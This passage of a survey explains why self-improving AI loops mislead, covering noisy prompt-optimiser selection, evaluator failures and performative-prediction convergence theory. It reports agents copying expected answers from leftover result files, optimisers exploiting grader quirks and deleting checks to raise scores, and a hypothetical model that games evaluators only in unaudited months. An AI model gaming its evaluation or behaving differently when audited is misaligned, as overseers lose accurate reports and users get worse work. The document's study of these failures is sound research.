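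ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models with 40 selection tasks. The starting prompt contained a deliberately harmful instruction, so removing it brought a large, known improvement. With greedy acceptance, 30% to 42% of adopted changes brought no real improvement on separate tasks. PACE adopted only the planted improvement.

Hu and Tang's complete runs were less encouraging. With 16 tasks, none of the three rules they tried beat greedy acceptance overall. The rules were a standard significance test, a rule that picks a rewrite on half of the tasks and confirms it on the other half, and a threshold calibrated on how often rewrites had helped in earlier runs. The calibrated threshold finished 2.1 ± 1.1 points behind greedy acceptance, and the confirmation rule 1.6 ± 1.2 points behind. On TREC, the significance test missed 7.4 points of real gain with the smaller model and 12.3 with the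 larger one.

ZayxShawn's loop had one large improvement to find, so a strict rule lost little by rejecting everything else, whereas on TREC much of the improvement came from smaller steps. Across eight runs, greedy acceptance adopted 22 changes with the smaller model and 19 with the larger, while the significance test adopted two with the smaller and one with the larger. With only 16 tasks, PACE would also have accepted few changes, because it requires at least eight more wins than losses. A stricter rule can't make up for the limited information in 16 tasks, so it avoids false improvements largely by rejecting real ones too.

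A stricter threshold did help in isolated decisions on fresh tasks. With 16 tasks, greedy decisions lowered real accuracy by an average of 0.47 points, while the calibrated threshold raised it by 0.28, mainly because it adopted fewer changes. This advantage disappeared in complete runs on reused tasks, where lock-in may already have led greedy acceptance to adopt fewer changes.

### Checking progress on unused tasks

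Measuring a loop's progress accurately is easier than improving its choices. Hu and Tang set aside 64 tasks that the loop never used for selection, and scored only the starting and latest instructions on them. This takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number that a loop with 16 selection tasks uses to score rewrites. Using these separate tasks removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7.

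That remaining error is almost as large as the average real gain in those runs, 6.2 points. So a 64-task check can show that a claimed 25-point improvement is really close to zero, but it can't show that a 3-point improvement is real. Hu and Tang estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred tasks. The check also stays unbiased only while nobody uses its results to decide which version to keep.

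Such checks would be useful for existing prompt optimisers. With 16 validation tasks and a strong starting prompt, GEPA's validation scores implied an improvement of 25 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the real improvements were 1.6 and 4.1 points. GEPA's developers report results on separate test sets, so this doesn't discredit their published gains, but a user who relies on the validation score could greatly overestimate the improvement.

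With 256 validation tasks, GEPA's scores were much more accurate, but its prompts were no better. Scoring each prompt used more of the fixed budget, so GEPA could try only about a tenth as many. MIPROv2, another optimiser, chooses from a fixed pool of proposed instructions and doesn't face that trade-off. On TREC, the larger validation set raised MIPROv2's real gain from 5.8 to 11.4 points.

### Why noise can favour shortcuts

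Multi-step agents add another source of chance error, because the same agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, studied seven methods for improving agents and measured the quality of 100 candidate skills (written instructions for an agent) on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. A selector that saw one attempt per task picked the better of two skills 49.7% of the time, which is about chance. Judges that read the full record of the agent's work did no better.

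They also re-scored every version produced in 16 complete runs. The loops' own scores had risen by 6.9 to 9.0 points on average, but when they scored the same versions eight times per task, the changes ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.2. The candidate pool contained good skills, so a lack of good proposals doesn't explain the failure.

Other agent studies have mixed results. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) let agents revise their scaffolds on Terminal-Bench without access to the tests. The revised scaffolds solved 67.4% of tasks, slightly fewer than the original's 68.2%. The original scaffold solved 72.3% when the model made five attempts at each task and chose one. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of long games with unfamiliar rules, revising the scaffold for each game did 80% better than spending the same budget on refining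 attempts. These games give detailed feedback and leave much room for improvement, so useful changes are easier to recognise.

Zeng and colleagues argue that a loop can accumulate only changes whose effects stand out from the noise in its scores. A modest improvement in skill often has too small an effect, but a shortcut that satisfies the grader on nearly every task has a large enough one. When scores are noisy, exploiting the grader's systematic errors can therefore be the easiest way to make lasting gains.

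To test this, the researchers examined the largest reported gains on twelve benchmarks. For each gain, they added one sentence from the optimised text to the original instructions. Across 27 combinations of model and benchmark, that sentence alone recovered a median of 90% of the gain. It typically exploited a quirk in the evaluation, such as a grader that credited only one answer format. When the researchers fixed the evaluations, for example by grading answers on their meaning, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

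Following a required format can be useful, for example to a customer whose software expects it, but these gains had been presented as evidence of better problem-solving. After the repair, the original agents already scored so well on several benchmarks that they had little room to improve.

Held-out tasks don't expose this kind of grading error if the same grader scores them. Zeng and colleagues saw large gains on held-out tasks too, until they repaired the evaluation. *HarnessBank* (2026) reports statistically significant gains on held-out tasks in six tests, which is good evidence that the gains aren't luck but doesn't rule out a grading error common to the old and new tasks. Changing the benchmark is a harder test, and *TransHarness* (2026) found that gains on the original tasks can turn into losses on a new benchmark. A held-out score can reveal systematic error only if it comes from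 a different evaluator, or at least a repaired one.

### Evaluator errors in production

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes several months of running prompt optimisation for contract analysis, compliance review and code assessment. The study lists eleven ways the evaluation failed. Several led the optimiser to adopt a worse prompt, or could have hidden the need for a better one.

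In one early system, a model rated the quality of codebases from 1 to 5, and an optimiser rewrote the model's instructions to bring its ratings closer to reference scores. One rewrite replaced the scoring rubric with a placeholder. The model then returned text that the scoring program could not read, and the program silently substituted a rating of 3 for every quality. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system promoted the prompt without a rubric. A human reviewer later noticed the problem.

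A constant rating can have a lower average error than an informative one if the informative one is consistently too generous. If experts rate three codebases 2, 3 and 4, and a model rates them 3, 4 and 5, the model ranks them perfectly but is off by 1 each time. A constant 3 is off by only 0.67 on average, although it doesn't distinguish between the codebases. The margin in Wahi's case was small enough that luck may have contributed, but testing more codebases would not have revealed that the rubric was missing.

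In another case, a program that converted reviewers' comments into reference labels marked some contract clauses as compliant when the reviewers had said they were not. The agent correctly pointed out that one agreement lacked required tax clauses, but the evaluator counted this as a false alarm. To raise the score, the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt, so an isolated grading error permanently removed the agent's ability to check for those clauses.

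In early tests, agents also copied the expected answers from files of previous evaluation results, left in a workspace they could read. On a set of 47 contract cases, they scored 100%, compared with 68.1% after Wahi removed the files and the agents' tools. The same thing happened on five other sets, where scores without the files and tools ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%. An optimiser given only the perfect scores would have had nothing left to improve.

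Wahi discovered the copying because one case had a faulty expected answer, which treated an ordinary full stop as a serious contract violation. The agents gave the same answer, which no honest analysis would have produced. Wahi later added such cases deliberately, along with other safeguards.

The earlier example of a prompt containing the judge's preferred terms came from the same project. The judge compared the agent's explanations with those of human reviewers and scored them higher when they used certain standard terms. Nobody gave the optimiser this information, but it still produced a fixed introduction full of those terms.

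The size of the resulting jump in approval, from 23.1% to 80.0%, is uncertain. Wahi gives no case counts for it, and the compliance sets that used this kind of judge had 9 to 19 cases. No single set of that size could produce both percentages, so the figures probably combine several sets or compare different ones. Chance could explain part of the rise, but probably not all of it.

The study has one author, all its models come from one company's family, and outsiders can't inspect the systems. Most test sets had fewer than 20 cases, and Wahi ran each measurement once. In the code assessment, a model calibrated on expert scores supplied the reference ratings for 39 of the 54 codebases. A table lists the gutted rubric among the changes that automatic checks rejected, but according to the text, the system promoted it. The cases are good evidence that these failures can happen in working systems,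 but they don't give a reliable estimate of how often.

### A score that rises at every step while the work gets worse

Wahi's failures involved bugs, bad labels and a judge with predictable preferences. A loop can also go wrong with a perfectly accurate test if the test measures only part of what matters. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves this for tests with a time limit.

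Suppose the goal is to solve as many tasks as possible, however long each one takes, but the evaluator counts only tasks solved within a time limit. It counts accurately and accepts a new program only if this score rises. Moser and colleagues construct a sequence of programs in which every update passes this test but solves fewer tasks in total than the program before it.

The starting program solves all six tasks, but each takes slightly longer than the time limit. Each of the first three updates makes one task fast and breaks another.

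| Program | Solved in time | Solved too slowly | Not solved | Timed score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Update 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Update 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Update 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The general version has 2k tasks, for any positive whole number k. After i updates, the program solves i tasks in time, solves 2k − 2i too slowly and fails on the other i. The timed score is therefore i, and the true score is 2k − i. Over k updates, the timed score rises from 0 to k while the true score falls from 2k to k.

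Each program can be written explicitly. It answers the first i tasks immediately, answers the middle tasks correctly but just after the time limit, and answers the last i incorrectly. The programs need no information about the evaluator beyond the time limit, and they don't have to react to its decisions. Both scores are exact, so the result doesn't depend on chance.

The proposition shows that such a sequence exists, but not that a real optimiser would follow it. At each step, a program that sped up one task without breaking another would earn the same timed score as the program in the sequence, so the outcome depends on which kind of change the optimiser tends to propose. Changes that save time by dropping difficult work are easy to imagine in a coding agent. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally re-evaluating with a longer time limit, which would reveal the lost tasks.

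At least with a time limit, the true score can never fall below the timed score, because any task solved within the limit is also solved without it. In the example the two scores meet at three, and from there the timed score can rise only if the true score does too. A judge that rewards vocabulary sets no such floor on the true score, because its approval rate can keep rising no matter how little the agent finds.

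## Performative stability and when retraining reaches it

In the loops described so far, the tasks and the evaluator mostly stayed the same while the model's drafts or instructions changed. When users react to a system, or engineers repair its evaluator, each new version changes the data the next version learns from. Retraining may then keep changing the model, or it may settle on a version that further retraining leaves unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues found conditions under which it settles. They wrote about predictive models, such as those used for credit scoring, where the mathematics is easiest to follow, but the terms in that mathematics have counterparts in a deployed language model.

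### Two ways for a model to be best

A loss function measures how badly a model with settings θ does on one data point, and the risk is the model's average loss over a distribution of data. Ordinary machine learning looks for the θ with the lowest risk on one fixed distribution. When predictions are performative, deploying θ produces the distribution D(θ), so a model's risk depends on which model produced the data. Risk(θ, D(φ)) is the average loss of model θ on the data produced by deploying model φ.

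A model's performative risk is its risk on the data that results from deploying it, PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)). The performative optimum, θₒ, is the model with the lowest performative risk. Finding it means comparing every model on the data that its own deployment would produce.

A performatively stable point, θₛ, has the lowest risk of all models on the data that θₛ produces, so a developer who refits to those data gets θₛ back. Another model might have lower risk on the data it would produce, but the developer can't tell this from the current data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for that reason.

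A developer can check for stability by collecting current data, refitting, and seeing whether the refitted model does better on that data. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that no such check exists for the optimum, because it would require knowing how all the other models perform on data nobody has seen.

Perdomo and colleagues study two ways of retraining. In repeated risk minimisation, the developer deploys θₜ, collects data from D(θₜ), and chooses as θₜ₊₁ the model with the lowest risk on those data. In repeated gradient descent, the developer takes only one step of size η downhill on the current risk before deploying again. Both procedures treat the latest data as fixed, and neither requires knowing how D depends on θ.

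The distribution map also depends only on the model currently deployed. Deploying the same model in March and in October must produce the same data distribution, whatever the developer deployed in between.

### A coin that responds to predictions

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. Each flip comes with a visible marker X, either +1 or −1. The model predicts a chance of heads of ½ + θX, and the true chance is ½ + μX + εθX. Here μ is the coin's bias apart from any effect of the prediction, and ε is how strongly the prediction shifts that bias. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted chance and the outcome (1 for heads, 0 for tails).

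Suppose μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, and the first model has θ = 0, so it always predicts 50%. When X is +1, the coin lands heads 70% of the time. The best fit to those flips is θ = 0.2, but deploying that model raises the chance of heads to 75%, so the next refit gives 0.25. Each refit follows θₜ₊₁ = 0.2 + 0.25θₜ.

| Model | θ | Predicted heads, X = +1 | Actual heads, X = +1 | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
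| Start | 0 | 50% | 70% | 0.250 |
| Refit 1 | 0.2 | 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| Refit 2 | 0.25 | 75% | 76.3% | 0.181 |
| Refit 3 | 0.2625 | 76.3% | 76.6% | 0.179 |
| Stable point | 0.267 | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| Optimum | 0.4 | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

The stable point solves θ = μ + εθ, which gives θ = μ/(1 − ε), or about 0.267. The performative risk is ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which here is 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.5θ². It is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.4.

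The optimal model predicts a 90% chance of heads when the true chance is 80%, and this error adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the loss. But the exaggerated prediction also makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. The unavoidable part of the loss, p(1 − p) for a coin that lands heads with probability p, is 0.160 at the optimum and 0.179 at the stable point. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025) describes the same trade-off, in which minimising performative risk gives up some accuracy for more predictable outcomes.

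Refitting also leads away from the optimum. If a developer deploys θ = 0.4 and refits to the resulting flips, the best fit is 0.3. The new model looks better on those flips, with a risk of 0.160 instead of 0.170. But once it is deployed, the coin leans less and the risk is 0.175. The next refit, to 0.275, again looks better on the recorded flips and does worse once deployed. A developer who judges each update on recorded data would see performance improve each time while actual performance declined towards that of the stable point.

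A developer can predict from the early refits where the series will end. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that when each refit is a fixed part plus a constant multiple of the previous model, three consecutive versions are enough to calculate the strength of the feedback. In the coin example, the first refit moves θ by 0.2 and the second by 0.05, so the ratio is ε = 0.25, and 0.2/(1 − 0.25) gives the stable point without further deployments. A developer who also knew the formula for this coin could go directly to the optimum. With real data, sampling error would affect both movements, and the ratio would be unreliable if the first movement were small.

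### The convergence theorem

Perdomo and colleagues prove convergence for a general class of models, subject to three conditions.

The first is sensitivity. The map D is ε-sensitive if the data distribution moves by at most ε for each unit of change in θ, measured by the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a pile of earth, this distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth times the distance it travels. For the coin, raising θ by 0.1 changes the chance of heads by 2.5 percentage points, which matches ε = 0.25.

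Joint smoothness with constant β limits how much the slope of the loss can change, where the slope is how fast the loss changes as θ changes. The slope may change by at most β for each unit of change in the data point or in θ. A small shift in the data therefore has only a limited effect on the direction and strength with which training adjusts θ.

Strong convexity with constant γ requires the loss on every data point to be a bowl-shaped function of θ, with curvature of at least γ everywhere. The bowl has a single lowest point, and tilting it slightly can't move that point very far. In a shallower bowl, where γ is smaller, the same tilt moves the lowest point further.

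If all three conditions hold and ε is less than γ/β, there is exactly one stable point, and repeated risk minimisation converges to it from any starting point. After t refits, the distance to the stable point is at most

(εβ/γ)ᵗ × the initial distance.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, state the condition as ρ = εβ/γ < 1. For the coin, β and γ are both 2, so ρ is 0.25, and the distance in the table shrinks to a quarter with each refit. At that rate, four refits remove more than 99% of the initial distance. With ρ = 0.9, the bound guarantees a 99% reduction only after 44 refits.

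Repeated gradient descent reaches the same stable point more slowly. For the coin, starting from 0 with a step size of 0.25, it gives 0.1, 0.163, 0.202 and so on. Perdomo and colleagues proved convergence only under a stricter limit on ε, but Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that later work extended the result to every ε below γ/β, with a suitable step size. The slope on the current data differs from the slope on the stable point's data by at most εβ times the model's distance from the stable point. This error shrinks as the model gets closer, and it is never large enough to turn a step in the wrong direction. Gradient descent doesn't find the optimum either, because each step leaves out how changing θ affects the coin.

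A stable point may exist even where retraining never reaches it. Perdomo and colleagues prove that one exists for any finite sensitivity if the loss is convex and continuous and the settings are confined to a closed, bounded region. The idea goes back to economists in the 1950s, who asked whether a published forecast could still come true after people reacted to it. They showed that some forecast would, provided the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. Retraining needs stronger conditions to converge, and Perdomo and colleagues give examples in which removing any one of those conditions keeps it from converging.

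### Why refitting brings models closer together

The proof compares two developers who deploy different models, θ and φ. Each refits to the data from their own deployment, producing new models G(θ) and G(φ). Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a simplified version of the argument in four steps.

1. G(φ) has the lowest risk on D(φ), so the average slope at G(φ) on those data is zero.
2. On the other developer's data, D(θ), the lowest point of the bowl is G(θ). Because the bowl has curvature of at least γ, the slope at G(φ) on these data is at least γ times the distance between G(θ) and G(φ).
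3. Steps 1 and 2 measure the slope at the same settings, so only the change of data can account for the difference. The two distributions are at most ε‖θ − φ‖ apart, where ‖θ − φ‖ is the distance between the deployed models. Each unit of movement in the data changes the slope by at most β, so the slope on D(θ) is at most βε‖θ − φ‖.
4. Together, steps 2 and 3 give γ‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ βε‖θ − φ‖. Dividing by γ shows that the refitted models are at most εβ/γ times as far apart as the deployed ones.

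When εβ/γ is below 1, refitting brings any two models closer together. The Banach fixed-point theorem then implies that refitting leaves exactly one model unchanged, and that repeated refitting converges to it. To get the rate of convergence, let φ be this stable model. Refitting doesn't move φ, so each round multiplies the other model's distance from φ by at most εβ/γ.

In the coin example, models with θ = 0 and θ = 0.4 have refits of 0.2 and 0.3, so a gap of 0.4 shrinks to 0.1, the largest gap the bound allows. In most problems the bound will be pessimistic, because the proof assumes that every shift in the data changes the slope as much as β permits and that all these changes push in the same direction. A loop can therefore converge even when εβ/γ is above 1.

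### How far a stable point can be from the optimum

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining ends near the optimum when the data respond only weakly to the model. If the loss changes by at most L per unit of change in a data point, every stable point lies within 2Lε/γ of every performative optimum.

The proof bounds the distance d between θₛ and θₒ by comparing their risks. On D(θₛ), θₛ minimizes the risk, which has curvature at least γ, so the risk of θₒ there is higher by at least γd²/2. But the risk of θₒ on D(θₒ) is no higher than the risk of θₛ on D(θₛ). Moving from D(θₛ) to D(θₒ) must therefore lower the risk of θₒ by at least γd²/2. The two distributions are at most εd apart, so this move can change the risk by at most Lεd. So γd²/2 ≤ Lεd, which gives d ≤ 2Lε/γ.

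This result doesn't require ε to be below γ/β, so it also covers stable points that retraining can't reach. But the bound can be loose. If θ for the coin can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, L is 2 and the bound is 0.5, which is half the range, while the actual distance is 0.133.

When the data respond strongly to the model, a developer may want to search for the optimum directly, but this is often much harder. The coin's performative risk contains the term (1 − 2ε)θ², which is negative when ε exceeds one half. The risk then curves downwards, so gradient descent may end at the wrong end of the range. Refitting still converges for any ε below 1, since β/γ is 1.

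### What changes with finite data

The theorem assumes that the developer knows the whole distribution D(θₜ) after each deployment. With a finite sample, refitting can at best get close to the stable point and stay there. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does so with high probability, but their proof requires a very large sample and an ε below γ/(2β), half the earlier limit. To get within δ of the stable point, the sample size per round has to grow roughly as (1/(εδ))ᵐ, where m is the number of dimensions of a data point. With ten features and one outcome, halving δ would take about 2,000 times as much data.

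That figure comes from the method of proof, which requires the sample to resemble the entire distribution. Gao and colleagues study the error in θ directly. They show that, under additional smoothness conditions, this error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n samples per round, so halving the error takes about four times as much data, regardless of the number of features.

They also show how errors carry over between rounds. A model that is slightly off because of sampling produces slightly different data, so the next model inherits part of the error and adds its own. For a single setting, suppose that each round of sampling adds variance s² and that refitting passes on a fraction g of any error. The variance then follows Vₜ₊₁ = g²Vₜ + s² and levels off at s²/(1 − g²). With the coin's g of 0.25, inherited error adds only about 7% to the variance. With g = 0.9, the variance levels off at more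 than five times the single-round value, s².

In a simulated lending market with strong feedback (g of about 0.57), Gao and colleagues tested 95% confidence intervals around the refitted model. Intervals that ignored error inherited from earlier fits contained the value the loop would have reached with unlimited data 88.8% of the time, compared with 94.7% for intervals that accounted for that error. An interval based on a single fit to the initial data contained the stable point in only 4.4% of runs, because the fit accurately estimated the best model for the initial data distribution, not the stable point.

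Developers also have to decide how much data to collect before each deployment. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that updating and redeploying after every observation can converge if the steps become smaller over time. This works well when the model has little influence on the data, but collecting a larger sample between deployments converges faster when the influence is stronger. Farina and Perdomo note that deployments are often scarcer than data, since a large platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release only a few dozen models a year. Cursor redeploys Composer far more often than that, on a five-hour cycle.

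### A simulation with loan applicants

Perdomo and colleagues tested their theory on a simulated bank that retrains its credit-scoring model while applicants adapt to it. They used records of 18,357 people from a public dataset, 45% of whom had defaulted on a loan. The model was a logistic regression with ten features. Applicants could alter three of them: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open, and how many real estate loans they had.

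Each applicant wanted a lower predicted risk of default but incurred a penalty that grew with the square of any change to their features. The best response was to move each adjustable feature by ε times the weight the model gave it, in whichever direction lowered the predicted risk. A larger ε means a smaller penalty for the same change. The changes did not affect whether anyone defaulted, so all of them were gaming. The simulation is an example of strategic classification, a special case of performative prediction in which people adapt to a published rule.

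Refitting converged within a few rounds when ε was small and did not converge when ε was large. In a version with only two features, the researchers could plot the model's path. The path ended close to the performative optimum when ε was small and swung back and forth when ε was large.

The theorem's limit was much stricter than the simulation required. The researchers added a penalty on large weights (regularisation) to make the loss strongly convex. This gave γ of about 0.054, while β was at least 2, so the theorem covers only values of ε below about 0.027. Of the values they tried, only 0.01 met this condition, but refitting converged at other small values too. Gradient descent also converged for small ε, although no value they tried satisfied the limit they had proved for it. Failing to meet the theorem's conditions is therefore weak evidence that a loop will be unstable.

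The researchers treated the records as the entire population, so the simulation had no sampling error. They also specified how applicants respond, using the same ε for everyone. The simulation illustrates the theory for a distribution map of the assumed form, but it can't show that real applicants respond this way.

### The same terms for a language model

For a deployed language model, θ can stand for whatever the loop revises. The table lists the main candidates and how each might change the data for the next revision.

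| What the loop revises (θ) | How it refits | How deployment could change the data, D(θ) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | An optimiser keeps the rewrite that scores best on recent tasks | Users send more of the requests that the current prompt handles well |
| Memory | An agent stores lessons from scored tasks | Earlier lessons affect which situations the agent meets next |
| Selection rule | Developers tune it on past winners | The rule decides which answers people see and rate |
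| Weights | Developers retrain on users' reactions | Users change their requests and ratings as they get used to the model |
| Judge | Engineers retrain it on the model's recent outputs | The model adapts its outputs to the new judge |

In the first four rows, the data are still tasks together with the scores that possible answers would receive, and the loss measures how badly an answer does on the proxy, such as the share of rubric criteria it fails. The mathematics doesn't include the intended objective. A prompt is performatively stable if no other prompt would get a better proxy score on the tasks and scoring that result from its own deployment. The performative optimum is the prompt with the best proxy score once its effects on users and judges are included. Either prompt could game the evaluator, so a proof that a loop converges, even to a point near the optimum, is not evidence that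 the work is good.

The router that Gao and colleagues studied fits the framework closely. They kept a Qwen2.5-1.5B model fixed and gave it a fast and a slow mode for answering school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA). The router used five input features to choose the mode for each of five attempts at a question. A fixed formula gave each attempt one point for a correct answer and subtracted 0.1 for every 1,000 tokens (pieces of text) generated. The researchers then refitted the router to predict which mode had produced the winning answer. In this setup, θ is the router's settings, and D(θ) shifts because a mode that gets more attempts can win more often.

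This loop has a stable point, and feedback near it is weak, so each refit passes on less than 7% of any error. Even so, a worst-case bound guaranteed that the router was within 0.001 of that point only after 55 rounds. At the stable point, a single routed answer scored 0.500 on average, compared with 0.483 when the router chose between the modes at random.

But the stable router is far from the best one for the task. On the mathematics problems, the slow mode averaged 0.713 and the fast mode 0.113, but the stable router chose the slow mode only 56% of the time and averaged 0.452. The design allowed up to 90%, which would have raised the average to about 0.65. The router was trained to predict which mode would win, with a regularisation penalty that pulled it towards an even split. This penalty probably explains much of the shortfall, but it also supplied the strong convexity that the convergence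 theorem needs. The router isn't gaming anything, but it shows that a loop can settle on a model that minimises its loss while performing only moderately well on the task.

The last row of the table reverses the roles, because the developers refit the evaluator. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then trains a language model to score well on it. The language model tends to find answers that the reward model overrates. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied a version that repeats the cycle, retraining the reward model each time on preferences about the latest language model's answers. In performative prediction terms, θ is the reward model, and D(θ) consists of answers from a language model trained against it, labelled with people's preferences. The loss is the reward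 model's error in predicting those preferences, so this loop refits to something closer to what people want than the reward model's own proxy score.

In their experiments, a much larger reward model stood in for human judges. Over four rounds, the gap between the trained reward model's scores and the stand-in's tended to narrow, and results were best when the researchers kept the preference data from all earlier rounds. Improvement slowed after the third round, and a small gap remained after the fourth. This is consistent with the loop approaching a stable point where some gaming persists, but four rounds are too few to tell whether it had settled or was still improving slowly.

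Hardt gives an exact result for a simpler loop with no evaluator, in which developers repeatedly train a language model on a mixture of fresh human text and text from the previous model. If a share λ of each training set comes from the previous model, and training reproduces the mixture exactly, the difference between the model's predictions and the human distribution is multiplied by λ each round. With 90% generated text, the difference halves in about seven rounds. If the developers instead keep all earlier text in a growing pool and add new text in the same proportions, each further halving multiplies the total number of rounds by about a thousand. These results don't carry over to loops in which an evaluator filters the generated text, because the filtered text no longer follows the model's own distribution.

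Repeated risk minimisation also assumes that the developer finds the best version for the current data each time. A prompt optimiser that tries four rewrites per round falls far short of that, so its progress is more like a series of small, unreliable steps. In a loop with a fixed evaluator and a fixed supply of tasks, ε is zero, and a single exact refit would reach a point that is both stable and optimal for the proxy score. If such a loop is still changing its prompt after twenty rounds, the cause is incomplete search or noisy scoring rather than a reacting environment.

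## When the loop does not settle

The convergence theorem requires a loss with a smooth, curved minimum and data that respond only weakly to the deployed model. Perdomo and colleagues used a small example for each condition to show that refitting can fail without it. In the table, θ is the model's only setting and y is the outcome after deployment.

| Missing condition | Loss | Outcome y | Result of refitting |
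|---|---|---|---|
| Finite sensitivity | (y − θ)², θ from 0 to 1 | 0 if θ ≥ ½, otherwise 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0, … |
| Strong convexity | βyθ, θ from −1 to 1 | εθ | 1, −1, 1, −1, … |
| Smoothness | K × max(−1, yθ) + (γ/2)(θ − 1)², K large | εθ | 2, −1/(2ε), 2, … |
| ε below γ/β | (y − θ)² | 1 + εθ, with ε ≥ 1 | runs off without limit |

A language model in a scoring loop has far more settings, but it can run into each of these problems. The theorem also assumes that the reaction depends only on the current version, which is often untrue of users and engineers.

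### Audits that switch on and off

Suppose a company refits a model's prompt every month to that month's scoring, and θ is the share of answers in which the model games its evaluator. The company learns θ from customers' complaints after the month ends. If θ was at least half, the company audits answers throughout the next month and marks down any gaming, so the best-scoring prompt produces no gaming. If θ was less than half, the company skips the audits to save money, and the best-scoring prompt produces gaming in every answer. The loss is the squared distance between θ and the share that scores best. This example is in the table's top row.

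| Month | Gaming in the previous month | Audits | Gaming this month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | off | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | on | 0% |
| 3 | 0% | off | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | on | 0% |

The auditors never find any gaming, because they work only in months when the model isn't doing it. Over a year, the model games its evaluators half the time, but someone who read only the audit reports would think it never did.

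No gaming rate is stable here. When the rate rises from just under 50% to 50%, the best-scoring share drops from 100% to 0%, so no finite ε can describe the reaction. The lowest possible loss is 0.25, at the performative optimum of exactly 50%, where the model still games in half of its answers.

Abrupt reactions like this occur wherever people act on a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of public schools in Wisconsin, which step in to help students whose predicted score falls below a cutoff. Students' chances of graduating jump at that cutoff. Release gates and account bans in scoring loops also have cutoffs.

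The loop can settle if the reaction is gradual. Suppose the share of gamed answers that scores best is 75% when the model never games, and falls by half a percentage point for each percentage point of gaming. Refits starting from 0% then give 75%, 37.5%, 56.3% and so on, approaching 50%. The model stops cycling but still games half its answers.

Another way to calm the cycle is to refit to the data from every earlier round instead of only the latest. Farina and Perdomo show that this brings θ close to ½. In the audit example, the monthly gaming rates become 100%, 50%, 33%, 50%, 40%, 50%, 43% and so on. The audits keep switching because the rate alternates between the cutoff and just below it.

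Their general result needs no assumption about how people react. It applies to any learning method with no regret, meaning that over many rounds its average loss comes close to that of the best single model chosen in hindsight for the same data. If the developer then deploys a version drawn at random from all those so far, the mixture is approximately stable, meaning that no single model would do noticeably better on the data it produces. The original cycle fails the no-regret condition because alternating between 0 and 1 gives a loss of 1 every round, while a constant ½ would have given a loss of 0.25 on the same data. Farina and Perdomo establish low regret for standard methods with convex losses, but a prompt optimiser that tries four rewrites a month has no such guarantee.

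### Losses without a curved minimum

The example without strong convexity shows that a very weak reaction can cause large swings. Let θ run from −1 for the shortest answers to 1 for the longest, and suppose users tire slightly of whatever length they have been getting. With β = 1, ε = 0.01 and a current θ of 0.1, y is 0.001 and the loss is 0.001 × θ. The best fit is then the shortest possible answer, although its loss is only about 0.001 lower than that of the current length. The next refit picks the longest answer, and the model keeps alternating between the two extremes forever. The point θ = 0 is stable, but refitting never reaches it from any other value.

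With a curved loss, the best fit would move only in proportion to the shift in the data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the need for strong convexity by comparing two effects of updating the model. Refitting lowers the loss on the current data, but deploying the new model shifts the data, which can raise the loss by an amount that grows with the square of the change in θ. Strong convexity ensures that the initial reduction also grows with the square of that change.

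The example without smoothness has a loss that stops improving once the model meets a target. Each refit goes just far enough to meet the target, but a small shift in the data can move it a long way. The model alternates between 2 and −5 when ε = 0.1, and between 2 and −50 when ε = 0.01, so the weaker reaction produces the wider swing. Unit tests and pass/fail criteria are even less smooth, because the score doesn't change until an answer passes.

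A language model's loss is not strongly convex in its weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) points out that the condition fails for most modern models and proposes measuring both the loss and the reaction in terms of predictions. Two networks with different weights but identical predictions then count as the same model. This makes sense for deployed systems, since users react to a model's outputs and never see its weights.

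Many common losses, such as the squared error between a predicted and an actual rating, are strongly convex in the prediction even when they aren't in the weights. Mofakhami and colleagues prove that refitting converges if √(Cε) × M/γ is below 1, where γ is the curvature of the loss in the predictions, M is its steepest slope, and C limits how much rarer deployment can make any kind of input. This version assumes that blending two available models always gives another available model. Without that assumption, they prove a weaker result for squared error, in which a sufficiently flexible network ends up only near a stable point.

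In exchange, the result requires a stricter measure of how far the data move, the chi-squared divergence. Deployment can change how often things happen, but the divergence is infinite if deployment makes something possible that was impossible before, such as an entirely new kind of request that users discover. Mofakhami and colleagues show that if the earth mover's distance is used instead, refitting can alternate between two models forever, however small ε is.

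Researchers tested the theory on a small neural network that scores loan applicants. Rejected applicants tried again with new values for the features they could change, much as people reword a post that a moderation system has blocked. The network settled at the strengths of applicant reaction where the theory predicted it would.

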